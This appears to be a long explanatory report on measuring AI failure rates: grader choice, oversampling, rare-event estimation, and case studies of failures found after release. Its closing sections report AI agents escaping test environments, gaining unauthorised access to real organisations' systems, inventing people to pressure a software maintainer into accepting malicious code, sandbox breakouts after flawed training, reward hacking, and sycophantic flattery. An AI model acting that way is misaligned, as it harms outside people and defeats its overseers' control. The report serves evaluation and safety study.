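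When a judgment depends on the grader's experience, the choice of graders can change the measured failure rate even if the sample of conversations is perfect. Suppose one group of graders considers 2% of responses demeaning and another considers 6% demeaning. A panel drawn equally from both would report an average of 4%, and a panel with nine graders from the first group for every one from the second would report 2.4%. Weighting the conversations cannot settle which figure is right. The laboratory has to decide whose judgment defines the failure and use graders who represent those people.

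### Finding more kinds of failure does not give their rates

The main argument for recruiting outsiders as red-teamers is that they can find a wider range of failures. Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025), in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, argue that laboratories' own teams are not varied enough and tend to look for harms that developers have already named. They describe three public exercises from 2024. The first, held with the ARIA pilot, was open to any adult living in the United States and enrolled 457 people. Another, organised with Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, tested for bias in nine countries and languages and produced material for new benchmarks.

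The argument for varied testers is plausible because testers tend to try what they know. Someone who has lived with a food allergy may ask a meal planner questions that a policy specialist would not. But Kennedy and colleagues do not compare how many failures a varied team and a laboratory's own team find when they test the same model for the same time. Without that comparison, it is hard to separate the benefit of variety from the benefit of having several hundred more people.

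Being clearly better at finding failures would not make a team's failure rates correct. Suppose a laboratory's team finds four kinds of failure that together affect 90 in every million responses to users. A more varied team finds those four and six others, which affect only another 3 per million. With a different model, the six new kinds might affect 500 per million. The red-teamers' records could be identical in both cases, because they list which attempts succeeded, not how often users do the same thing.

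Methods that help find failures can also make a sample less representative. For an in-person exercise in October 2024, the organisers chose red-teamers from the 30 highest scorers in the first event. This is a sensible way to find people who can break a model, but it makes the testers even less like ordinary users.

A panel that matches the public in age, sex and country would represent the product's users but not their conversations. If a tenth of users send half of all messages, and the model fails in 0.02% of responses to them and 0.1% of responses to everyone else, the true failure rate is 0.06%. A panel in which everyone completes the same number of sessions would give an estimate of 0.092%. Weighting can correct this if the organisers know how much each person normally uses the product. Asking occasional users to test for longer would not correct it, since Hicke and Tomlinson found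 that heavy users already behave differently from other users in their earliest conversations.

Assigned tasks create another mismatch. ARIA's field testers wrote their own messages, but NIST made television the subject of a third of their main tasks. Before each task, they had a "free play" session in which they could use the application to learn about any topic. These sessions are closer to natural use, but their focus on learning leaves out people who want comfort, company or a finished essay.

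Recruited testers could provide better estimates of failure rates if organisers chose them at random, let them use a model for their own purposes over several weeks and recorded how much they used it. In the Pew Research Center's polling studies, panels recruited from random home addresses had less than half the average error of volunteer samples. A thousand people contributing 100 responses each would match the size of the WildChat sample, but would provide weaker evidence than 100,000 independent responses because one person's conversations tend to resemble each other. If participants agreed to publication, outside evaluators could replay the conversations with each new model. Sheahan and Carroll call for newer and richer public data of this kind, especially for agents, and want laboratories to check it against their private traffic. People would probably still withhold some conversations,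 possibly the same ones they already refuse to share with the laboratory.

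## Estimating failures too rare to observe in a test

A random sample of conversations can be representative and still miss a rare failure. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A deployment simulation of one million conversations has about a 10% chance of containing it. By the rule of three, a laboratory would need 30 million conversations for a 95% chance of including the failure.

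A failure can be this rare for two reasons. One prompt in 10 million might make the model fail every time, or an ordinary prompt might make it fail once in 10 million attempts because a language model's output is partly random. Some methods are designed to find the rare prompts and others the rare responses, but the failure rate in deployment always depends on how often users send each prompt.

### Oversampling with known chances

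Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more of the conversations in which misbehaviour is likely, then correcting for the skew. The laboratory can make this correction with inverse-probability weighting because it sets every conversation's chance of selection in advance. Red-teamers also concentrate on risky cases, but they record only what they tried, not how likely each case was to be selected.

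Pinterest uses this method to measure how often users see posts that break its rules. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that has run daily for over a year. The system draws posts with probability proportional to their views multiplied by a risk score from the company's safety models. A small constant added to every score gives even harmless-looking posts some chance of selection. The score affects only this selection, and a language model then labels the posts.

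A laboratory could do the same with stored conversations before it replays them with a new model. Suppose a screening model reads the users' messages and marks 1% of conversations as risky. The laboratory can grade 20,000 responses and takes half of them from the marked conversations.

| | Marked as risky | Not marked |
|---|---|---|
| Share of traffic | 1% | 99% |
| Responses graded | 10,000 | 10,000 |
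| True failures per 100,000 | 400 | 1 |
| Failures expected in the sample | 40 | 0.1 |
| Amount each failure adds to the overall estimate, per 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.9 |

The last row is each group's share of traffic divided by the number of responses graded. On average, the estimate is 40 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 9.9, or about 5 failures per 100,000, which is the true rate. Dividing 40 failures by all 20,000 responses would instead give 200 per 100,000. *RealCompanion* (2026), a benchmark built from long-running real conversations, also has a proportional sample and an enriched one, and reports them separately because a pooled figure would describe neither population.

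The estimate is correct on average but rarely in a single test. About 90% of the time, the unmarked sample contains no failures and the estimate is around 4 per 100,000. If the sample contains one failure, the estimate rises to around 14, because a failure there counts as much as 99 among the marked conversations. Unmarked conversations produce a fifth of all failures but account for 96% of the estimate's variance.

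Oversampling therefore helps less than the 40 observed failures suggest. The standard error is 3.2 per 100,000, compared with 5.0 for a uniform sample of 20,000, so the estimate is about as accurate as one from a uniform sample of 49,000. If the screening model had caught every failure, the estimate would have been as accurate as one from a uniform sample of about a million. The most accurate split would put only 17% of the budget into marked conversations, which would lower the standard error to 2.7. But it would leave the laboratory with about 13 failures to study instead of 40. The laboratory would also need a rough idea of both failure rates to calculate that split.

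The weights magnify grading errors here too. If the grader wrongly flags one harmless response in 10,000, it will produce about one false alarm in each group. The one among unmarked conversations adds 9.9 per 100,000, which raises the estimate from 5 to about 15. Dobi and colleagues check for estimates that depend on a few heavily weighted cases and have experts review those cases when a result looks suspicious. In the example, the experts would usually have only one or two flagged responses to read.

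### Extrapolating from near misses

A query that causes no failure in one attempt may still cause one in a thousand attempts. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call a query's chance of causing a failure on a single attempt its elicitation probability. They measure this probability for every query in a test set and use the highest values to forecast the highest value in a much larger set.

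Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*). Extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums, implies that under fairly general conditions the highest scores rise roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries. They fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it to larger numbers of queries.

As a simplified example with two points, suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the top 1% have elicitation probabilities of at least 10⁻⁶ and the top 0.1% of at least 10⁻⁴. Narrowing the set tenfold reduces the size of the exponent by a third, from 6 to 4. If each further tenfold narrowing does the same, the exponent will fall to 2.67 for the worst query in 10,000 and to 1.78 for the worst in 100,000. That last query would cause a failure about 1.7% of the time, even though the test may not have produced any failures.

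For their main experiment, Jones and colleagues had a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual refusals write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They usually measured the probability that a model would respond to a query with one particular harmful sentence, which they could calculate directly from the model's word probabilities. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest such probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and was too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, was too low 72% of the time.

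The method assumes that test queries and deployment queries come from the same distribution. This held in the experiment because Jones and colleagues split one pool of generated queries into test and deployment sets. If staff write the test queries, the line forecasts the failure rate of the worst query among 100,000 staff queries. Suppose one user message in 10,000 is of a kind no employee thought of, and the model fails on half of those. A deployment of 100,000 messages would include about ten such messages and produce about five failures from them, while the forecast from the staff set might still put the worst query's failure rate at 1.7%.

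*Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* shows that such forecasts are usually too high, which is the safer error, but can be too low when the test set misses a rare kind of input that often causes failures. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) proposes training models to make the forecasts more accurate. The training repeatedly splits a pool of inputs at random into a small part and a large part, and penalises the model when the small part poorly predicts the highest scores in the large part. If staff wrote the whole pool, both parts lack the same inputs, so the training cannot correct for them.

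### Estimating the probability of rare prompts

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) study models that always give the same answer to the same prompt, so an output is rare only if the prompts that produce it are rare. Their prompts are strings of tokens (words or pieces of words), such as random English words or fragments of Python code. They draw each token independently from a list with known frequencies, so they can calculate the exact probability of any prompt.

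Wu and Hilton tested methods for estimating how often a model would choose a particular next token. They used eight prompt distributions and very small models with one, two or four layers. The tokens they chose had true probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and they had measured those probabilities with about 4.3 billion random prompts. Each method could run the model only about 65,000 times.

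Importance sampling oversamples prompts that are likely to produce the target token, then corrects for this with the same kind of ratio that can be used to weight staff conversations to match production traffic. Wu and Hilton point out that any red-teaming method could provide an estimate this way if these ratios were known. Nobody can calculate them for a person who invents attacks.

Wu and Hilton's other approach, activation extrapolation, estimates the probability of the rare output without searching for prompts that cause it. In the more successful version, they record the numbers inside the model just before it chooses a token and split each record into two uncorrelated parts. They then combine every first part with every second part, which turns 65,000 records into more than four billion artificial ones. The estimate is the share of these that would produce the target token. It is accurate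 only if the two parts are independent, and uncorrelated parts can still be dependent.

Wu and Hilton scored the methods with a loss that depends on the ratio between the true and estimated probabilities. On the four-layer model, the average losses were 2.62 for the best constant guess, 2.16 for activation extrapolation, and 1.92 and 1.48 for the two versions of importance sampling. The best score, 1.48, is about what a method would get if it overestimated every probability elevenfold or underestimated every one almost fourfold.

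Importance sampling fails if the search finds no prompt that triggers the behaviour. According to *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), this often happens with the rarest targets, and the estimate then falls to zero. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* argues for methods that don't need to find a failing input, because there may be too many possible inputs to search. Wu and Hilton give the extreme case of a model that computes a cryptographic hash (a scrambled code) of its input. Finding an input that gives a particular code is practically impossible, but estimating the code's probability is easy because the output behaves as if it were random.

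Nobody knows the exact probability of each message that a user or an employee might write. Wu and Hilton suggest using a separate generative model to define the prompt distribution. A laboratory could train this model on production traffic, as far as its privacy rules allow. If it used staff prompts instead, the estimated probability of failure would be for text like its staff's, and messages unlike theirs would hardly affect the estimate.

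### Making a model fail more often

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) look for rare responses to a fixed prompt. They gave five small open models 313 openly harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public test set. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most likely next word, it gave harmful responses to 1.6% of the requests. When it answered each request 10,000 times with some randomness, it gave at least one harmful response to 74% of them.

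To avoid generating so many responses, Angell and colleagues make a copy of the model and change its internal activations in a direction associated with refusal, so that the copy produces harmful responses more often. They weight each harmful response by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy. This method matched the estimates from ordinary sampling while using a tenth to a twentieth as many responses, and it could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 responses.

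The method estimates a separate probability for each prompt, so it assumes no distribution of prompts. An estimate for a prompt written by staff may be accurate for that wording but badly wrong for a user's wording of the same request. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, reword 309 of the requests 25 times each, without trying to make them more effective. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated chance of a harmful response was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst of the 25 rewordings.

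Angell and colleagues also used 30% of the reworded requests to predict the worst cases among the other 70%, with good results. Both parts came from the same 309 requests, so this doesn't show that staff prompts can predict users' prompts. They acknowledge that they used fixed data sets, and they consider a realistic model of what users ask an extremely valuable next step.

Coverage problems can also arise among the responses. A comment under the LessWrong post *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts* imagines a model that sometimes insults users, calling them "numbskull" or "buffoon". If the altered model says "numbskull" more often but not "buffoon", an extrapolation from its behaviour can miss "buffoon" and underestimate the total rate of insults. With importance sampling, "buffoon" would rarely appear but would carry a very large weight when it did, like a failure among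 the unmarked conversations in the oversampling example.

In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) try to prevent this by limiting how far the altered model moves from the original while they train it to produce the event. For particular tokens that appear with probabilities between one in 10 million and one in a billion, their method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, with training included. These events are much simpler than a harmful plan or a deleted database, but Yang and colleagues chose events whose true probabilities they could check.

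Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, compare a model before and after safety training, then push its behaviour back past where it was before that training, until failures are common enough to count. They extrapolate from there to the rare rate. Each estimate used up to about 1,000 labelled responses, and 37 of the 41 estimates were within a factor of three of direct measurements, at failure rates as low as about one in 100,000. They also tried reweighting the same failures, which was more accurate when a failure could take only one form but sometimes far off when it could take several.

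Most of these methods need access to the model's internal workings or its full word probabilities, which outsiders usually lack for commercial models. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that avoids building an altered model by repeatedly shifting sampling effort towards partial responses that seem likely to end in failure, but it still uses the model's internal signals to choose those responses.

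### New abilities and new uses

None of these methods can estimate the rate of a failure that depends on a use nobody has tried yet. Suppose a new model is the first that can run a small company's payroll for a month without supervision. Users of the old model never asked for this because it would not have worked. The stored conversations contain no such request, so the laboratory cannot select one however heavily it oversamples risky traffic. Williams and colleagues accept that stratified sampling would not be enough if old prompts fail to bring out a new model's abilities.

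Staff can write a payroll task, and the methods for rare responses could then estimate how often the model fails on it. But the overall failure rate also depends on how many customers will hand over their payroll, how they will word the request and what access they will give the model. An error in any of these could matter far more than the error in Reichherzer and colleagues' estimates, most of which fell within a factor of three.

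Wu and Hilton discuss a way to look for catastrophic behaviour without predicting what users will do. A laboratory would define a distribution of inputs wide enough to give every possible future input at least a tiny probability, then estimate whether the model would ever behave catastrophically on it. The definition of catastrophe would have to be strict enough that the model could not satisfy it by accident. The method could reveal a danger that has not appeared in any past conversation, but the estimated probability would apply to the artificial distribution and could be far from the rate in deployment.

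Jones and colleagues suggest continuing to measure elicitation probabilities after release. The queries would then come from real users, including any who had found new uses for the model, and the laboratory could take a rise in the maximum probability as a warning before the first failure.

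## Failures that users found after release

When users discover a failure after release, the laboratory may have tested the wrong prompts. It may also have tested the right conversations but measured the wrong thing, or managers may have received a warning and released the model anyway. One way to identify coverage error as the cause is to ask whether the laboratory would have caught the failure if it had applied the same graders and release rule to a random sample of what users went on to ask.

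### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In late April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model that ChatGPT used at the time, and users quickly found it far too agreeable. It flattered people, reinforced their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) lists examples that users reported, including praise for a plan to sell "shit on a stick" and approval of a decision to stop taking medication. OpenAI completed the rollout on a Friday, changed the system prompt late on Sunday and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

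*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes OpenAI's checks before release. The new model generally did well on fixed evaluation sets for subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users. Some experienced staff who talked to the model felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new model to a small number of real users and comparing their ratings, preferences and usage with those for the old one. These users seemed to like the new model. No test in the release process measured sycophancy, and OpenAI trusted the users' reaction over the staff's unease.

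The A/B test is the best evidence that coverage error was not the main cause. It sampled the same public that found the failure days later, so flattering responses probably appeared in it. But OpenAI was measuring approval, and people often approve of flattery. Suppose users give a thumbs up to 70% of ordinary responses and 90% of flattering ones. If an update makes 10% of responses flattering, overall approval rises from 70% to 72%. Testing the update on more users would only have made the case for releasing it look stronger.

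The update had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's reward signals during training. OpenAI was therefore judging the model partly by a measure it had just trained the model to improve. OpenAI believes that this and several other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The internal testers were much less representative of the public, but they gave the better warning because they judged the model's behavior better. They knew OpenAI's Model Spec, a published document that describes how its models should behave and discourages sycophancy. Users have little reason to consult it when a model has just praised their ideas. The testers' warning was still vague. Staff had discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but nobody explicitly flagged it during the hands-on testing, and some testers were more worried about tone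 and style.

Willison (2025), in a commentary also titled *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, considers OpenAI's biggest mistake to be trusting the automated evaluations and the A/B test over the testers. Georgetown Law also criticises the decision to release, and asks who approved the update and what results it had to achieve.

The decision may have looked more reasonable at the time than it does in hindsight. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, and it doesn't say how often testers had such doubts. If some testers had felt uneasy about every update, their unease would not have helped identify the bad one. Still, staff could have estimated a failure rate with little effort by reading a few hundred responses from the A/B test and counting how many had the quality that bothered the testers.

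Coverage error played a smaller part. OpenAI concedes that its fixed evaluations "weren't broad or deep enough" to catch the problem. It also says that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that this use had not been a primary focus. In an earlier statement, quoted by Georgetown Law, the company said it had not fully accounted for how users' interactions with ChatGPT "evolve over time". A short A/B test mostly captures people's first reactions to a model, and flattery may take longer to do harm or become irritating. But even with a perfect sample of conversations, OpenAI would have needed a grader that checked for sycophancy. By August, it was grading randomly selected responses to real users for sycophancy.

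The company added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking releases over behaviour problems, even when the evidence is qualitative. It also planned to let volunteers try some models early, although volunteers may differ from other users.

### Bing Chat's long sessions

The failures of Microsoft's Bing Chat came much closer to a pure coverage error. In February 2023 the company opened the chatbot to preview users in more than 169 countries. Microsoft reported in *The new Bing & Edge*, its account of the first week, that in sessions of 15 or more questions the chatbot could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into responses that were unhelpful or had the wrong tone. A few sessions lasted two hours, and some people were chatting for entertainment, a use that Microsoft had not fully foreseen. Because 71% of users gave its answers a thumbs up, average approval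 gave little sign of the problem.

Microsoft soon limited users to 5 exchanges per session and 50 per day. When it relaxed the limits slightly a few days later, it wrote in *The new Bing and Edge* that long, intricate sessions were "not something we would typically find with internal testing". Microsoft was unusually direct in admitting that staff testing had missed a type of session in which the model failed more often.

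Tests that miss even a small share of conversations can greatly underestimate the failure rate. In another post, *The new Bing & Edge*, Microsoft said that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. Suppose that 10% of those conversations went wrong, compared with 0.01% of all others. Tests confined to shorter conversations would give a failure rate of 0.01%, while the true rate would be about 0.11%, eleven times as high. Long conversations also contain a disproportionate share of responses. If each had at least 25 responses and the others averaged three, the long conversations would produce at least about 8% of all responses.

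Microsoft did not publish failure rates by conversation length, so the size of the coverage error is unknown. Its preview users were not a random sample of the public, and many were deliberately testing the chatbot's limits.

Microsoft's cap on the length of Bing Chat conversations reduced the coverage error by limiting users to the short conversations that staff had been testing, rather than by changing the tests. The original cap also made the chatbot ineffective for technical tasks such as coding, according to Tech Newsday's *Microsoft increases Bing Chat's session limit*.

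### New questions for Google's AI Overviews

In May 2024, Google launched AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above its search results, across the United States. According to Google's *AI Overviews*, its preparations included red-teaming, samples of typical real searches and tests on a share of live traffic. Within weeks of the launch, people were sharing summaries that recommended eating rocks or using glue to keep cheese on a pizza.

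Google says practically nobody had searched "How many rocks should I eat?" before screenshots of the answer spread. There was little serious writing on the subject, so the AI summary relied on a satirical article that had been copied to a geology software company's website. The suggestion to put glue on pizza came from a joke on a discussion forum. Some new searches seemed designed to produce errors.

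A random sample of searches from before the launch almost certainly would not have included the question about rocks, though a sample from after it might have. The coverage error therefore came from a difference between past and future traffic, which the product helped to cause by giving people a reason to ask silly questions. Google's staff could still have tested the general problem by writing questions that have few reliable sources online, without guessing which one would become famous. Google did not say in its account whether its red-teamers tried this.

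Google reported how often AI Overviews violated its content policies, which is unusual for a company explaining an embarrassing failure. It found violations on fewer than one in 7 million unique queries that produced an Overview. The figure covers only harmful, obscene or otherwise prohibited content, not every wrong answer, and it counts each query once however many people type it. If the only violating query among 7 million became popular enough to make up one in 10,000 searches, the failure rate per search would be 700 times the rate per unique query.

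A 2026 assessment of the same product considers its safety for children and teenagers, whom adult staff may represent poorly. Common Sense Media's *Google Search* gives its lowest rating to both AI Overviews and AI Mode, Google's conversational search. Its testers found that the two features missed clear signs of suicidal thinking and approved of disordered eating. Common Sense Media (2026) discloses that some of its funders make products it evaluates, but says it has full editorial independence.

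These failures came from a deliberate test, so they don't show how often young people encounter them. They also don't show why Google released the features in this state. Google may not have tested such searches, or it may have tested them and applied a different standard.

### Long conversations and mental health in ChatGPT

Two and a half years after Bing's long sessions, OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) reported a related weakness in ChatGPT. Its safeguards work more reliably in short, common exchanges, and parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation gets longer. The model might correctly suggest a suicide hotline at first but, after many messages, give an answer that breaks the rules.

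A test set of short exchanges would make such a model look too safe. OpenAI doesn't say that its tests were limited to short exchanges, and its Production Benchmarks already included conversations with many turns. Coverage error is a plausible cause, but the company's account doesn't establish it. OpenAI also reports that its classifiers sometimes underestimated how serious a message was and failed to block it. A better sample of conversations would have exposed that fault only if a more accurate grader had read them.

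Even a test of whole conversations can miss risks that span several chats. Someone may mention suicide in one chat and ask an apparently harmless question in another the next day. A grader who reads only the second chat may see nothing wrong with a helpful answer. In this case the sampling unit has to be the user. OpenAI was studying the problem in August 2025, and its *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes updates that help the model detect risks that emerge over time.

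In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* estimated how often such conversations occur and reported test results for an updated GPT-5. The table shows these figures and the fall in failures that the test results imply.

| Possible sign in the conversation | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Acceptable responses to hard prompts, before and after | Fall in failures on hard prompts | Estimated fall in failures in production |
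|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 27%, 92% | 89% | 65% |
| Suicidal thoughts or plans | 0.15% | 0.05% | 77%, 91% | 61% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 50%, 97% | 94% | About 80% |

The hard prompts exaggerated the improvement for psychosis and emotional reliance. For psychosis, an 89% fall would leave 11% of the original failures, but the production estimate leaves 35%, about three times as many, and the gap is similar for emotional reliance. One likely reason is that OpenAI built both sets around cases that its existing models had handled poorly (*Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, 2025), which favours a newer model. However, the two measures are not fully comparable, because OpenAI graded the hard prompts on several safety conditions at once and had introduced other safeguards in the product.

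OpenAI reports a 65% fall in production failures but not the failure rate before or after it, so the fall is consistent with very different numbers of remaining failures. ChatGPT users were sending about 2.5 billion messages a day that summer, so the 0.05% with signs of suicidal thinking would be about 1.25 million messages a day. If the updated model handled 1% of those badly, it would fail 12,500 times a day. If it failed on 9% of them, as it did on the hard prompts, it would fail about 112,500 times a day.

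Estimates of how common these conversations are also depend on the detector. If 0.01% of messages really show signs of psychosis or mania, a detector that finds them all but wrongly flags one in 10,000 other messages will flag about 0.02%. OpenAI warns that its estimates may change significantly for reasons like this. Judging the responses is also difficult, and the clinicians who rated them agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time.

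The tests for psychosis and emotional reliance did not exist when OpenAI launched the earlier model in August. The company later ran them on that model and found that it responded acceptably to only 27% of the psychosis prompts and 50% of the emotional reliance prompts. The missing metric was probably also a gap in coverage, because a laboratory that builds a separate test set for each kind of harm usually has neither the prompts nor the grader for a kind it leaves out.

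### Incidents that came to light through outside evaluations

Anthropic made a broader admission in its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1, writing that recent cases, including publicly disclosed incidents in cybersecurity tests, "were caught by external evaluators, not by these internal evaluations". The evaluators were specialists rather than ordinary users, and the models in the cybersecurity incidents were running without their usual safeguards against hacking.

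On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped a test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs. In six runs, which Anthropic groups into three incidents, Claude had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. An outside company, Irregular, provided the test environment, but Anthropic found the incidents itself. The prompt told Claude that the environment was not connected to the internet, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular had realised that it was.

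These failures were already in Anthropic's records, some of them since April, so the immediate problem was that nobody had looked. In an August follow-up, Anthropic acknowledged that it had generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts after the fact. Reviewing a random 1% of the 141,006 runs would have given it about a 6% chance of seeing any of the six.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) caught a separate incident on 28 July. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise with several models. The models had internet access and ran without their developers' cybersecurity filters. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions aimed at real people or organisations. Claude Mythos 5 took such actions in 9 of its 43 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people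 to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused.

Coverage may have mattered more in this case. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, and later agents found and used what it had left behind. Situations with several agents are an acknowledged blind spot of Anthropic's automated audit. A fuller audit might not have revealed the behaviour, though, because AISI's exercise also had unusual features, including faulty instructions that made some tasks seem impossible to solve within the rules.

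Those conditions also mean that 9 in 43, or 21%, is not a failure rate for customers. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely the behaviour is elsewhere. Even for the exercise itself, the figure is less precise than one from 43 independent runs, because some agents reused others' work.

### What case reports leave out

Most of these accounts describe failures but don't include the number of conversations that went well. Microsoft referred to "a handful of cases", and the examples of GPT-4o's flattery came from users who chose to publish them. How well known a failure becomes depends on how readily people notice and share it, as well as on how often it happens.

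The number of user reports can be a poor guide to how common a failure is. Suppose one failure occurs in 100 of every million responses, and one in 10,000 users who see it report it. Another occurs in one of every million responses, and one in 50 users who see it report it because it is funny. A billion responses would produce 10 reports of the first failure and 20 of the second, although the first is a hundred times as common. Advice to eat rocks is easy to recognise as a failure and fun to share, while someone whose delusion a chatbot has confirmed may see nothing to report.

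Some reports are false. Google says many of the circulating screenshots were fakes, including some that showed dangerous advice about smoking during pregnancy and leaving dogs in cars. A laboratory can check a report against its logs, but outsiders usually have to trust its account. Companies also write most of the explanations of these failures. Microsoft's statement that internal testing would not typically find long sessions is probably true, but it helped to justify testing an unfinished product on the public.

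Failures that testing prevented rarely become public. If one laboratory catches 95 of 100 serious failures before release and another catches none of five, each will have five public incidents. Counting incidents cannot distinguish a laboratory with excellent tests and a dangerous model from one with poor tests and a safer model. For the same reason, a collection of published cases cannot show what share of all failures comes from coverage error.

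Anthropic checks its training environments for flaws that would reward a model for cheating, and suspects that this work "may have prevented more severe alignment incidents". To test this, it deliberately trained a model on 80 environments with such flaws. In simulations, the model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems, and it misbehaved more than Anthropic's public models. The experiment supports the company's suspicion but probably exaggerates the benefit of the checks, because every environment in it was flawed. When Anthropic reviewed its normal mix of environments in the spring, it flagged just over 10% of them for problems of any kind.

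Once users have reported a failure, a laboratory can often measure how common it is. It can write a grader for the behaviour and apply it to random samples of responses from before and after the release, as OpenAI's researchers did for calculator hacking when they retrospectively simulated GPT-5.1's release. If the failure appears in the responses collected during testing, the sample was adequate but the laboratory lacked a metric for the failure. If it is absent from a large sample of those responses but common among users, the test conversations probably did not cover the kinds of use that produce it. OpenAI could have run this check on the responses from its GPT-4o A/B test, but its account of the episode does not report a result.
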